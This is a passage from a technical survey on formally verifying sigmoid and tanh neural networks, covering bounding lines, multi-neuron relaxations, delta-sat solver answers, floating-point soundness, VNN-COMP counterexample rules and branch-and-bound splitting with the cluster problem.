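The final bound depends only on the height of the lines at one corner of the input region, so a line that is loose on average does no harm if it is accurate there. Zhang and colleagues call a choice of lines network-wise tightest if no other choice gives better bounds on any output. For one hidden layer, they find it by gradient search. For more layers the problem is non-convex, and they prove an answer only for a special case. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, and each input's weights into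 the first layer share one sign, then lines that touch the ends of each curve are the tightest.

That theorem covers a limited case. In a network with non-negative weights, every neuron reaches its minimum at the same corner of the input box, so interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of each output. NeWise's lines reproduce that range, while VeriNet's and DeepCert's do not. The reported gains in average certified radius are up to 96% on sigmoid networks. The headline figure of 251% comes from a table of standard deviations, not averages. The non-negative networks have only about 40% accuracy on small colour photographs.

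Among ordinary networks with both positive and negative weights, NeWise had the largest average radius on all 11 convolutional ones, exceeding DeepCert's by 0.6% to 36%. On the 9 fully connected ones, its average radius was 5% to 12% smaller than DeepCert's and VeriNet's.

If no fixed rule for choosing the lines is best in every case, a tool can adjust them for each verification query. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2025) do this for the sigmoid in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*. Their method relies on a tangent's slope α determining its intercept. The sigmoid has slope α at the points d where cosh(d) = 1/(2α) − 1. The upper tangent touches the curve at the positive solution, so its intercept is σ(d) − αd. For α = 0.2, d is 0.962 and the line is 0.2x + 0.531.

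The α-sig method starts with a slope for every neuron and repeatedly adjusts all the slopes in the direction that raises the lower bound on the margin function. After each step, it clips every slope to its valid range. The steepest valid slope is usually that of the tangent through an endpoint. Every intermediate set of lines is valid, so the method can stop at any time with a sound bound.

Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN, a version of CROWN that also tunes its bounds, on random untrained networks with four hidden layers. With 500 or 1,000 neurons per layer, α-sig's bounds were 0.03% to 1.06% tighter in the first experiment, and it ran 8 to 20 times faster. With 5 or 10 neurons per layer, its bounds ranged from 14.6% tighter to 31.8% looser. Chevalier and colleagues attribute the looser bounds to the intervals [l, u] for the hidden neurons, which α-sig took from interval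 arithmetic, while α-CROWN computed better ones. An optimal line over an interval that is too wide can give a looser bound than a suboptimal line over a narrower interval.

Someone has to derive and prove each of these formulas by hand. *LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) automates this for any activation function. The tool samples the function at a few points and uses a linear program to find the lowest line that lies above all the samples. That line may still dip below the curve between samples, so a local optimiser estimates the largest violation and the tool shifts the line up by that amount. dReal, a solver that works to a tolerance δ, then checks that no violation is left. If the check fails, the tool raises the line slightly and repeats the check.

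For example, take the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5] with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The lowest line above these samples is about 0.204x + 0.511. It falls below the curve by at most 0.016, near x = 0.91, so the final line is about 0.204x + 0.527. (Paulsen and Wang print 0.104x + 0.649 for the first step, but that line is already below the curve at the sample 1.5.)

LinSyn helps most with functions that other tools have to break into simpler operations. On a digit classifier with the GELU activation, it certified 72% of inputs, compared with 1% for AutoLiRPA, which bounds each of GELU's component operations separately. On a recurrent network with sigmoid and tanh, the two tools performed about the same, at 91% and 93%, because good hand-made bounding lines already exist for these functions and left little room for improvement.

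### Why a safe network can fail in one pass

For the two-neuron network, better lines tighten the bound on g, but not enough to prove the property in one pass. With τ = 0.31 the property is true on all of [0, 2], and a verifier would ideally prove it in a single pass over that interval. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 0.9993 on g, and bound propagation with a midpoint tangent and a chord gives 0.8227. Moving the tangent to its best point, where the neuron's input is 1.338, lowers the bound to 0.5487, still far above 0.31.

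Adding more lines wouldn't help. On [0, 2], tanh(2x) is concave, so even infinitely many tangents would give an upper boundary no tighter than the curve itself. The tightest convex lower boundary for tanh(x) is the chord, 0.482x. The best upper bound from enclosing the two neurons separately is therefore 0.5487, the maximum of tanh(2x) − 0.482x, which occurs at x = 0.669.

At that x, tanh(x) is 0.584, but the enclosure allows values as low as 0.322. The real network outputs only 0.287 there, so the point is a spurious counterexample, which violates the property in the approximation but not in the network.

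Even when each neuron's enclosure is as tight as it can be on its own, the enclosures together allow combinations of values that the network never produces. Researchers call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. Because of it, a property with a positive margin everywhere can stay undecided on the first pass, however carefully a tool chooses its lines. One remedy is to split the region into narrower cells, where the chord lies closer to the curve.

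Extra lines do help when a tool starts with poorly chosen ones. Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks*, use star sets, which describe the possible values in a layer as a centre plus a combination of directions whose coefficients obey linear inequalities. A star set can hold up to four lines per neuron, and a linear program finds the bounds. One of their examples is the output

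y = 0.3 tanh(0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 0.4 tanh(−0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂)

with both inputs between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds y by 0.41 and DeepPoly's two lines by 0.21. Four lines and a linear program give 0.15. The true maximum is about 0.12.

Solving linear programs for every neuron is slow. On tanh networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the full star method took about 2,000 seconds for 100 images of digits, and it timed out after five hours on all the larger networks. Choi and colleagues propose relaxed star sets, which compute each neuron's interval by fast backward substitution and keep the additional lines only for the final description of the output. The version with four lines took 26 seconds on the same 100 images at the smallest perturbation, and it verified up to 40% more images than DeepPoly across the test. Where the full star method finished, it verified at most 17% more images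 than the relaxed one.

### Enclosing several neurons together

The barrier comes from treating neurons one at a time, so the direct remedy is to enclose several together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) draws the same distinction for ReLU networks, where single-neuron methods ignore dependencies between neurons. For g, a perfect joint enclosure of both neurons would give a bound of exactly 0.3003, because a weighted sum of outputs has the same maximum over a set of points as over the smallest convex shape containing them.

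Computing that shape is usually intractable for a whole layer, according to *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (2024), so methods settle for small groups and simplified inputs. PRIMA, the method of Müller and colleagues, handles groups of three neurons as follows:

1. It bounds the three inputs, along with their sums and differences, which gives 26 inequalities.
2. It cuts each neuron's input range in two, which makes up to eight pieces, and encloses the curves between tighter lines on each piece.
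3. It merges the pieces into one convex shape, adding one neuron's output at a time, with a fast algorithm that may overshoot the exact shape but never cuts into it.
4. It adds the resulting inequalities for all groups to a linear program that bounds the output.

The merging step makes the method practical for curved activations. An exact algorithm can take minutes for a single group of three tanh or sigmoid neurons, whereas PRIMA takes about 10 milliseconds. The simplification in the first step loses information, however. For g, it would keep bounds on the two neurons' inputs and on their sum and difference, but not the fact that one input is exactly twice the other.

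On eight tanh and sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, PRIMA verified 14 to 34 more images out of every 100 than DeepPoly. The largest gain was on the 9×100 tanh network, from 18 images to 52. PRIMA took between 28 and 336 seconds, while DeepPoly took a second or less. On the fully connected networks, PRIMA also used linear programs to tighten the hidden neurons' intervals, so the gains there don't come from the joint enclosures alone.

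Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, try to get most of the benefit of joint bounds in less time. They score the neurons by how much their loose bounds affect the output, pick two or three from a single layer, and compute joint bounds only for those. The other neurons keep their ordinary lines. Their example is a small network of ReLU and absolute-value neurons whose output is always positive. DeepPoly bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, which leaves the sign undecided. Joint bounds on two neurons narrow the range to between 0.1 and 26.1, which proves the output is positive.

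They built the method into Marabou, an established verifier, where it replaces only the first round of bounds. On a network that mixes sigmoid with a variant of ReLU, Marabou solved 27 of 36 questions with the partial method, 18 with DeepPoly's bounds, and 18 with joint bounds for nearly all neurons. This is a small test, since all 36 questions concern one image. On a second network, with ReLU, multiplication and softmax, Marabou solved all 36 questions with joint bounds for nearly all neurons and 29 with the partial method. However, the joint bounds took an average of 6,485 seconds per solved question, compared with 54 for the partial method.

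## When "violated" is not certain

If the bounds can't prove a property, an input that breaks it still shows that the property is false. "Violated" should be the easiest result to trust, because anyone who has the network can check such an input by running it. But some reported violations exist only in the tool's approximation or within its tolerance, and others appear on one computer but not another.

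### Searching for a counterexample

Most tools search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because the search takes little compute. The standard method is a gradient attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the region, computes how the margin function changes with each input, and moves every input a fixed step in the direction that lowers the margin. If a step leaves the region, the method moves the point back to the nearest edge. After a set number of steps, it starts again from another random point.

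In the two-neuron network with τ = 0.29, a search that starts at x = 1.5 and takes steps of 0.1 moves left, because the margin function falls in that direction. After nine steps it reaches a counterexample at x = 0.6, where g ≈ 0.2966. If τ is raised to 0.30028, just below the peak of g, only inputs between about 0.5287 and 0.5326 fail. The search then alternates between 0.6 and 0.5 and never lands in that interval.

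A finer search around the best point found so far would catch this case. SobolBox, one of the tools in Ladner and colleagues' account of the 2026 contest, works this way. It spreads samples evenly over the region, refines the most promising ones with two optimisers, and then searches around each optimum for a violation. SobolBox also reports "unsat" when the optimisers find no violation. A thorough search is often right, but it doesn't prove that no violation exists, and the tool's developer calls these answers unsound. SobolBox gave 204 of them in the main part of the contest, and the organisers penalised only two of its answers in total.

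Simple searches find most of the counterexamples that the best tools find. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal contest entry, runs PGD and then bound propagation (CROWN, then α-CROWN), without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, against 1,182 for the winner, αβ-CROWN. The gap was much larger for proofs, with 544 for SuperSimple and 1,982 for αβ-CROWN.

The tool has to run every candidate counterexample through the real network before reporting it, because a point from a linear relaxation may be spurious, like x = 0.669 in the two-neuron example. A bug in the code that writes the answer can also make a counterexample invalid. A last-minute bug in the contest entry Agate did this, and the organisers accepted none of its counterexamples. They counted 955 wrong answers against Agate, which finished last with a score of zero.

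### Narrowing and splitting boxes

dReal is a general-purpose solver for formulas over real numbers, and it handles tanh and the sigmoid directly instead of replacing them with lines. As in a VNN-LIB file, the formula describes a violation of the property. As Murthy, Das and Islam (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks to Parameter Quantization*, describe it, dReal has two possible answers:

- unsat: no input satisfies the formula, so the property holds.
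- δ-sat: some input satisfies the formula once its constraints are loosened by δ, a small number that the user chooses.

For the two-neuron network with τ = 0.3003, the question is whether any x in [0, 2] has g(x) ≥ 0.3003. The true answer is no, since the maximum of g is 0.300283. A simplified version of the solver's loop goes like this:

1. Narrow the box by removing parts that can't contain a solution.
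2. Compute an interval that is certain to contain every value of g on the box. If the top of the interval is below τ, discard the box.
3. If the interval reaches τ but is no wider than δ, stop and return the box as δ-sat.
4. Otherwise cut the box in half and repeat the loop on each half. If no boxes remain, return unsat.

The narrowing step runs the formula backwards. A violation needs tanh(2x) ≥ 0.3003 + tanh(x). On [0, 2], tanh(x) is at least 0, so tanh(2x) must be at least 0.3003, which means x ≥ 0.155. Likewise, tanh(x) can be at most tanh(4) − 0.3003 ≈ 0.6990, which means x ≤ 0.865. One pass cuts the box from [0, 2] to [0.155, 0.865] without splitting, and a second pass gives [0.245, 0.756]. Later passes remove less and less, because inputs near the peak come very close to satisfying the formula, so at some point it's quicker to split the box.

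Suppose δ = 0.001. Splitting eventually produces a box such as [0.5303, 0.5309], where interval arithmetic puts g between 0.29982 and 0.30074. That interval contains τ and is only 0.00092 wide, so the solver stops and returns δ-sat. This answer is correct under the definition of δ-sat because every point in the box has g(x) ≥ τ − δ = 0.2993, even though none of those points violates the property.

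With δ = 0.00001, the same interval is far too wide to stop at, so the solver keeps splitting. Once a box at the peak is 0.00002 wide, the top of its interval is 0.300298, which is below τ, and the solver discards it. It discards every other box for the same reason and returns unsat, proving that g(x) ≥ τ has no solution. It could not have returned δ-sat at this setting, because even the loosened question, g(x) ≥ 0.30029, has no solution.

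### What to do with a δ-sat answer

The next step is to run the network on a point from the returned box. At x = 0.5306 the output is 0.30028, which is below 0.3003, so the candidate fails the check. The question is then undecided, because the check rules out only that input.

A failed check doesn't even mean that the property is probably true. Take τ = 0.29 and δ = 0.001. The solver may stop at the box [0.4248, 0.4252], where interval arithmetic can't rule out an output of 0.29. The output at the middle of that box is 0.2899, and no point in the box is a violation, but an interval of real violations begins just outside it, at x ≈ 0.4253.

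In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) used dReal on a network that estimates a car's distance to a lane marker from a camera image. They trained a second network to generate the image for any given distance and yaw angle (the angle between the car's heading and the line), and joined the two networks so that the verifier had only two inputs. The estimating network has 64 tanh neurons, and the image-generating network ends in sigmoids. The property is that the estimate is within 0.25 of the true distance. Serrano and colleagues divided the inputs into a 20 by 20 grid and labelled each cell as proved correct, containing a failure, or undetermined. Before calling dReal, they tested the centre of each cell, which quickly catches many of the failing ones.

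When dReal gives no definite answer, they advise running it again with a smaller δ, but warn that this may never produce one. They attribute this to the undecidability of real arithmetic with functions such as the exponential. Whether the problem is undecidable for sigmoid and tanh is an open question, but the warning still holds because, if the margin is exactly zero, δ-sat is a correct answer for every δ, however small. If the margin is positive, dReal is guaranteed to find a proof once δ is smaller than the margin.

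If the property is false, a smaller δ doesn't guarantee a real counterexample either, because the solver can keep stopping just outside the failing inputs. The solution is to raise the threshold by δ. With δ = 0.001, the query g(x) ≥ 0.29 becomes g(x) ≥ 0.291. A δ-sat answer then means that some input has g(x) ≥ 0.290, which is a real violation, at least in exact arithmetic. An unsat answer means that g never reaches 0.291. If the user runs both queries, the result is undecided only if the margin is within δ of zero.

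False alarms take little time to handle when each check is small. LinSyn's dReal checks cover one activation function at a time, and Paulsen and Wang report that the whole process typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of lines. Whole networks are much harder to check, and Serrano and colleagues name scale as the main obstacle to wider use of verification tools.

### Proofs on paper, networks in floating point

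All of this assumes exact arithmetic. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near 0.786, the value of tanh(2x) at the peak of g, are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. If τ exceeded the true maximum by 10⁻⁸, a proof that g stays below τ would be correct, but the network could still output a number above τ.

Jia and Rinard (2020) turned this into an attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier for ReLU networks that translates each question into an optimisation problem for the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi computes in double precision, while the networks run in single precision.

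The attack looks for verification queries with a tiny margin and then exploits rounding errors. Jia and Rinard start with an image whose label MIPVerify has proved robust. They gradually darken it, aiming for two brightness levels at most 10⁻⁷ apart, only one of which MIPVerify reports as robust. They then use the verifier to find the permitted perturbation of the robust image that comes closest to changing its label. Finally, they add random noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of the perturbed image, keep whatever lowers the score of the correct class, and repeat up to 1,000 times. Noise this small changes the output almost at random because it changes how hundreds of additions round.

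They tried 32 images from each of two data sets on five implementations of the same convolution step, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network mislabels even though MIPVerify had "proved" that no such image exists. An implementation using a fast method called Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. In 18 cases, the implementation mislabeled the starting image without any random noise.

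These images were artificially darkened, so the attack is little evidence of how often a proof about an ordinary photograph is wrong. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples within the certified radius of unaltered test images.

Loose bounds give some accidental protection against rounding error. CROWN, the bound propagation method, proved robustness for 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original digit images but for none of the darkened ones, because its error was much larger than the margin. However, CROWN isn't safe against someone who designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network in which one neuron is exactly at its activation threshold and the output compares that neuron's value with 10⁻⁷. CROWN certified the network, but rounding alone invalidated the certificate on all five implementations.

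Proving robustness for a slightly larger region than necessary is a tempting fix, but it gives no guarantee, because nobody has bounded the rounding error that the extra room is supposed to cover. Jia and Rinard suggest two sounder approaches:

- Round every bound outward, so that the verifier's interval also covers the rounding. This works only for the implementations that the analysis models, and a switch to Winograd convolution or to lower-precision hardware can invalidate it.
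- Restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are large compared with the worst possible rounding error, the computer can round each result to the exact value, and the error disappears.

PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 contest and supports the sigmoid, takes the sound-bounds approach. It encloses the possible values of each layer in a zonotope, which is a star set whose coefficients can each take any value between −1 and 1. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers promised floating-point soundness without qualification, and the tool ran on a machine with no graphics processor. In their 2026 description they promise it "on CPU", and that year PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor. A user who needs the guarantee therefore has to know whether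 PyRAT used the graphics processor to compute a particular answer.

Engineers sometimes round a network's weights to fit it onto a phone or a sensor. Murthy and colleagues used dReal to bound how much this can change the output. For a single sigmoid neuron that predicts a cat's sex from its height and weight, they report a maximum change of 0.007 if each weight moves by up to 0.005, and 0.051 if each moves by up to 0.01. For a network with three hidden ReLU neurons, the reported maximum falls from 0.166 to 0.083 when the permitted movement doubles. That can't be right, because the larger range includes the smaller one. The bounds a solver reports therefore need checking, as its counterexamples do.

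### Which counterexamples count

The contest organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. When tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to prove it, because its answer is the one that a single run of the network can confirm. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the organisers were already ignoring the output a tool claimed for its counterexample in 2025 and recomputing it with ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks.

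Up to 2025, the check allowed a fixed tolerance on the constraints to account for small rounding differences. Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can hold under the original constraints but fail under the loosened ones. One tool could then correctly prove the original property while another produced an accepted counterexample. Since an accepted counterexample overrules a proof, the tool with the correct proof could lose 150 points.

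Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie in the region with no tolerance. If the output computed by ONNX Runtime also violates the property with no tolerance, the counterexample is correct and overrules any proof. If the output violates the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample earns full points in a separate category but can't be used against a tool that proved the property.

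The two-neuron network shows the difference, supposing that the old tolerance was also 10⁻⁴:

| Property | Submitted x | g(x) | Old rule | 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g ≤ 0.29 on [0, 2] | 0.5 | 0.2995 | Accepted | Accepted, overrules a proof |
| g ≤ 0.3003 on [0, 2] | 0.5306 | 0.30028 | Accepted | Full points, can't overrule a proof |
| g ≤ 0.29 on [0.6504, 2] | 0.6503 | 0.290006 | Accepted | Rejected |

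The last two properties are true. In the bottom row, the network exceeds 0.29 at the submitted input, but that input is outside the region.

Contradictory answers can still both earn 10 points under the new rule, but a near miss no longer penalizes the tool that was right. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because ONNX Runtime rounds too. They fixed its version and the type of processor so that anyone can reproduce the verdicts, but a borderline counterexample might still get a different verdict on another machine.

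### Planting counterexamples to catch false proofs

Checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, but most proofs have no equally quick check. If a tool wrongly reports "verified", people discover the mistake only if somebody finds a counterexample, and for the hardest questions nobody does.

One set of 200 questions in the contest concerns vision transformers, a type of image classifier. Its designers removed the questions for which a strong PGD attack found a counterexample. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported every question in the set as verified, but this result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported all 200 as verified, while the next best, αβ-CROWN, verified 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its answers may all be correct, but the organisers have no way to check. On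 other sets, they penalised ten of ACT's answers.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, deal with this by training networks that contain counterexamples known only to the people who built them. They generate random inputs with random labels and give half of them a planted counterexample near a corner of the permitted box. The other half have none, so that developers can't assume that every question is false. The training has two competing goals:

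- At each planted point, the wrong class should beat the right one, but the training stops pushing once the lead reaches 0.01. A bigger lead would make the point easier to find.
- Everywhere else in the box, the network should resist a gradient attack. Each training step reuses the perturbations from the last 300 rounds, because otherwise fixing one weak spot tends to reopen an earlier one.

Zhou and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD at 5,000 steps each and with a stronger combination of attacks, and kept only the planted points that survived. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, including 18 in two tanh networks and 11 in two sigmoid networks. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly labeled inputs, while the permitted perturbation was 0.2 or 0.5. A gradient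 search can easily miss such a small region.

Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers on properties known to be false, and three of them wrongly "verified" some. The 2023 version of Marabou "verified" all ten false properties of one tanh network. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi but haven't identified the cause. The 2024 version didn't repeat the mistake. αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT made mistakes on networks with average pooling, a layer that averages small patches of an image. Both tools rely on the library auto_LiRPA, which silently assumed that the patches never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have since fixed this. Before the fix, the two tools would have confirmed each other's false proofs, so agreement between verifiers is weak evidence if they share code.

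The tools missed most of the hidden counterexamples. None found any of the 18 in the tanh networks. In the sigmoid networks, αβ-CROWN found 4 of 11 when it split the input region. This averages 65% per network because the average gives equal weight to a network with one hidden counterexample and a network with ten.

The 2026 contest included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 questions. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none of the counterexamples, but stronger tools found most of them:

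| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| αβ-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

NeuralSAT lost 1,200 points to the eight penalties, more than four times what it gained from correct answers. The published totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show which kind of mistake it made. Both networks in this version use only ReLU, so the results don't show whether a tool bounds sigmoid or tanh correctly.

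## Splitting the input region

Computing bounds once and searching briefly for counterexamples leaves many regions undecided. The usual next step is to cut an undecided region into smaller boxes, where the bounds are tighter, and try again on each. The boxes cover the region, so if the verifier proves the property on every box, it holds on the whole region.

### Branch and bound on boxes

Optimisation researchers call this loop branch and bound. For a margin function f, it runs like this:

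```
queue ← [the whole region]
while the queue is not empty and time remains:
    B ← first box in the queue (remove it)
    c ← midpoint of B
    if f(c) < 0: return "violated", with counterexample c
    L ← lower bound on f over B
    if L > 0: discard B
    else:
        i ← the input with the longest interval in B
        cut B in half across input i
        add both halves to the end of the queue
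if the queue is empty: return "verified"
else: return "undecided"
```

This version tests only midpoints and leaves out the gradient attack that usually comes first.

The simplest rule is to cut the longest interval, which makes most sense after rescaling the inputs so that their units don't decide the order. A tool can also use the linear bound a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c from bound propagation and cut the input with the largest product of |aᵢ| and interval length, since that input contributes most to the spread of the bound. Any rule has to keep cutting every input whose interval is still long, because otherwise that input's share of the error would never shrink.

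### When the loop ends

Suppose the margin is μ > 0 and the bounds converge, meaning that the gap between L and the true minimum of f over a box goes to zero as the box shrinks. Then there is a width w₀ such that the gap is smaller than μ on any box whose sides are all at most w₀. Such a box has L > 0, so the loop discards it. An input whose interval has length Wᵢ reaches w₀ after log₂(Wᵢ/w₀) halvings, rounded up. The sum of these numbers over all inputs is the maximum splitting depth, so the loop examines finitely many boxes and returns "verified". Interval arithmetic and linear relaxations both converge, so this argument applies to every sigmoid or tanh network with a positive margin.

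The argument doesn't need every cut to improve the bound, and some cuts make it worse, because αβ-CROWN re-optimises its lines after each cut and can end up with worse ones. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, measured this on five ReLU networks, where the tool cuts neurons rather than inputs. Between 96.6% and 99.9% of the cuts left the bound at least as good as before.

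Suppose f is negative at some input p. Since f is continuous, it is also negative on a neighbourhood of p. The loop never discards a box containing p, because a sound L is at most f(p). It keeps halving the boxes around p until one fits inside the neighbourhood, and the midpoint of that box is a counterexample. If f(p) = −v, and changing each input by at most d changes f by at most Gd, then the midpoint of any box containing p is a counterexample once every side is shorter than 2v/G.

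For the two-neuron network g(x) = tanh(2x) − tanh(x) on [0, 2] with threshold τ = 0.29, the loop finds a counterexample in the second box it checks. The midpoint of [0, 2] passes, but the midpoint of [0, 1] is 0.5, where g ≈ 0.2995 exceeds the threshold. For τ = 0.30028, the threshold at which a gradient search with steps of 0.1 bounced between 0.5 and 0.6, the loop needs five halvings to reach [0.5, 0.5625], whose midpoint, 0.53125, lies inside the narrow failing interval.

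If the margin is exactly zero, the loop may never end, because no midpoint can be a counterexample and a sound lower bound on a box containing the minimiser can't be above zero. Accepting L = 0 as a proof would help only if the bound were exact at the minimiser. That can happen at a corner of the region, where the lines may touch the curves, but not at a peak like the one in g.

### The two-neuron network, cell by cell

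On a cell [a, b], interval arithmetic bounds g above by tanh(2b) − tanh(a). Near the peak, this bound overshoots by about 0.764 times the cell's width, because both tanh terms rise at that rate there. The cells at the peak must therefore be at most about 0.0127 wide for τ = 0.31 and 0.000022 wide for τ = 0.3003, which takes eight and 17 halvings of [0, 2], respectively.

Only the cells near the peak have to become this narrow. The half [1, 2] drops out after one cut, because g is at most tanh(4) − tanh(1) ≈ 0.2377 there. Running the loop with interval bounds, and then with a midpoint tangent for the first neuron and a chord for the second, gives these totals:

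| Threshold | Bound | Narrowest cell | Boxes examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | Intervals | 0.0078 | 69 |
| 0.31 | Lines | 0.125 | 13 |
| 0.3003 | Intervals | 0.000015 | about 1,900 |
| 0.3003 | Lines | 0.0039 | 35 |

With linear bounds, a cell centred on the peak could be about 0.013 wide for τ = 0.3003. Halving happens to put a cut at 0.53125, very close to the peak at 0.5306. The midpoint tangent is least accurate at the ends of a cell, so the two cells that meet at this cut need one more halving than a cell centred on the peak would.

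To draw a map, the loop has to continue after it finds a counterexample, and it also needs an upper bound on f to show that a whole cell is violated. With τ = 0.29 and 256 cells of width 0.0078, the map looks like this:

| Bound | Proved safe | Undecided | Violated | Undecided | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 0.391 | 0.391 to 0.469 | 0.469 to 0.617 | 0.617 to 0.680 | 0.680 to 2 |
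| Lines | 0 to 0.422 | 0.422 to 0.430 | 0.430 to 0.648 | 0.648 to 0.656 | 0.656 to 2 |

Interval arithmetic leaves 18 cells undecided, ten at one end of the violated strip and eight at the other. Linear bounds leave only two undecided, the mixed cells that contain both inputs that satisfy the property and inputs that violate it.

### The cluster problem

For τ = 0.3003, nearly all of the 1,900 boxes crowd around the peak. The number of undecided cells after each round of halving shows how the crowd builds up (from eight halvings on, the interval counts are estimates):

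| Halvings | Cell width | Undecided with intervals | Undecided with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 6 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 11 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 22 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 43 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.00049 | 85 | 0 |
| 14 | 0.00012 | 157 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.000031 | 182 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.000015 | 0 | 0 |

Du and Kearfott described this in 1994 and named it the cluster problem. According to *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013), they were also the first to connect it to how fast the bounds improve. A bound has convergence order β if its error on a box of width w is at most K·w^β for some constant K. Interval arithmetic has order 1 and linear relaxations have order 2.

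A short calculation gives the number of undecided cells for n inputs. Near a minimum inside the region, f is roughly μ + λr²/2, where μ is the margin, r is the distance from the minimiser and λ is the curvature (taken to be equal in all directions). A cell can stay undecided only if f somewhere in it is at most K·w^β. While the cells are wide enough for that error to be much larger than μ, this happens inside a ball of radius

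r ≈ √(2K/λ) · w^(β/2).

Dividing the ball's volume by the volume wⁿ of a cell gives

N ≈ γₙ · (2K/λ)^(n/2) · w^(n(β−2)/2),

where γₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

With order 1, N grows as w^(−n/2), so each halving of every side multiplies the number of undecided cells by 2^(n/2), which is 1.41 for one input and 8 for six. The growth stops only when w reaches μ/K, so the peak number of undecided cells is proportional to (1/μ)^(n/2). Wechsung and his coauthors get the same expression with a tolerance ε in place of μ, because an optimiser has to find the minimum to within ε, while a verifier only has to determine whether it is positive. With order 2, N stays the same however small the cells become.

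For one input, γ₁ = 2. The interval bound has K = 0.764 and the curvature of g at its peak is 1.66, so the formula gives 1.92/√w undecided cells. At a width of 0.00195 this is 43, which matches the table. The later rows have fewer undecided cells than the formula gives because the margin is no longer negligible.

A bounded number of cells can still be a large one. Wechsung and colleagues point out that comparing volumes misleads when n is large. The volume of a ball goes to zero as n grows, which wrongly suggests that clusters vanish in high dimensions. They count the boxes needed to cover the ball instead. For order 2, and a minimiser at the centre of its box, their upper limits depend on how K compares with the smallest curvature λ:

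| K | Boxes needed at most | With six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 |
| λ/8 to λ/4 | 1 + 2n | 13 |
| λ/4 to 3λ/8 | 1 + 2n² | 73 |
| above 9λ/4 | exponential in n | |

The lines in the two-neuron example have K ≈ 0.30 near the peak, between λ/8 ≈ 0.21 and λ/4 ≈ 0.41. The limit is therefore three undecided cells, and the loop left two or three in every round from the second to the eighth. Better lines settle some boxes at once, and by making K smaller they can also reduce an exponential cluster to a few cells. However, if the minimiser is at a corner shared by several boxes, 2ⁿ of them contain it. *Back-boxing* can avoid this by deliberately placing a box around the minimiser.

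Clusters form only where f flattens out. At a corner of the region, f can have its smallest value while sloping steadily upward into the interior. The points where f is within K·w of its minimum then fill an area whose width is proportional to w, so even interval arithmetic leaves a constant number of cells. Kannan and Barton (2017), in *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization*, prove more generally that first-order bounds can be enough when the constraints determine where the minimum lies. This probably matters for robustness questions, where the worst input often lies on the edge of the permitted box.

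Second-order bounds are also possible without lines. *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (Dym, 2020) uses a bound that only has to be correct on the box containing the minimiser. If the minimiser is inside the region, the slope of f is zero there, so f at the midpoint of that box can exceed the minimum by at most Mr²/2, where M limits the second derivative and r is the distance from the midpoint to a corner. If f(midpoint) − Mr²/2 is positive for every box, the minimum is therefore positive, even if the formula is not a valid bound on the other boxes. For g, M is about 3.85, and splitting the region into cells 0.0059 wide proves τ = 0.3003 with one run of the network per cell, plus a check of the two ends of the region. The difficulty for a deep network is finding M, because limiting the second derivatives over a box is another bounding problem.

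*Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) lists another remedy, which is to prove that a small box contains no minimiser other than the one already found and then remove the box from the search.

### Along a decision boundary

When a region contains both safe and unsafe inputs, the undecided cells line up along the surface where f = 0. Suppose this surface has area A and the cells are cubes of width w. The number of cells it passes through is about A·s/w^(n−1), where s depends on the surface's direction. It is 1 when the surface is parallel to a face of the cells and √n when it cuts all the axes at the same angle. Loose bounds add cells on both sides. If f changes at a rate G across the surface, a bound error of K·w^β leaves an extra band about 2K·w^β/G thick, so the undecided volume is roughly

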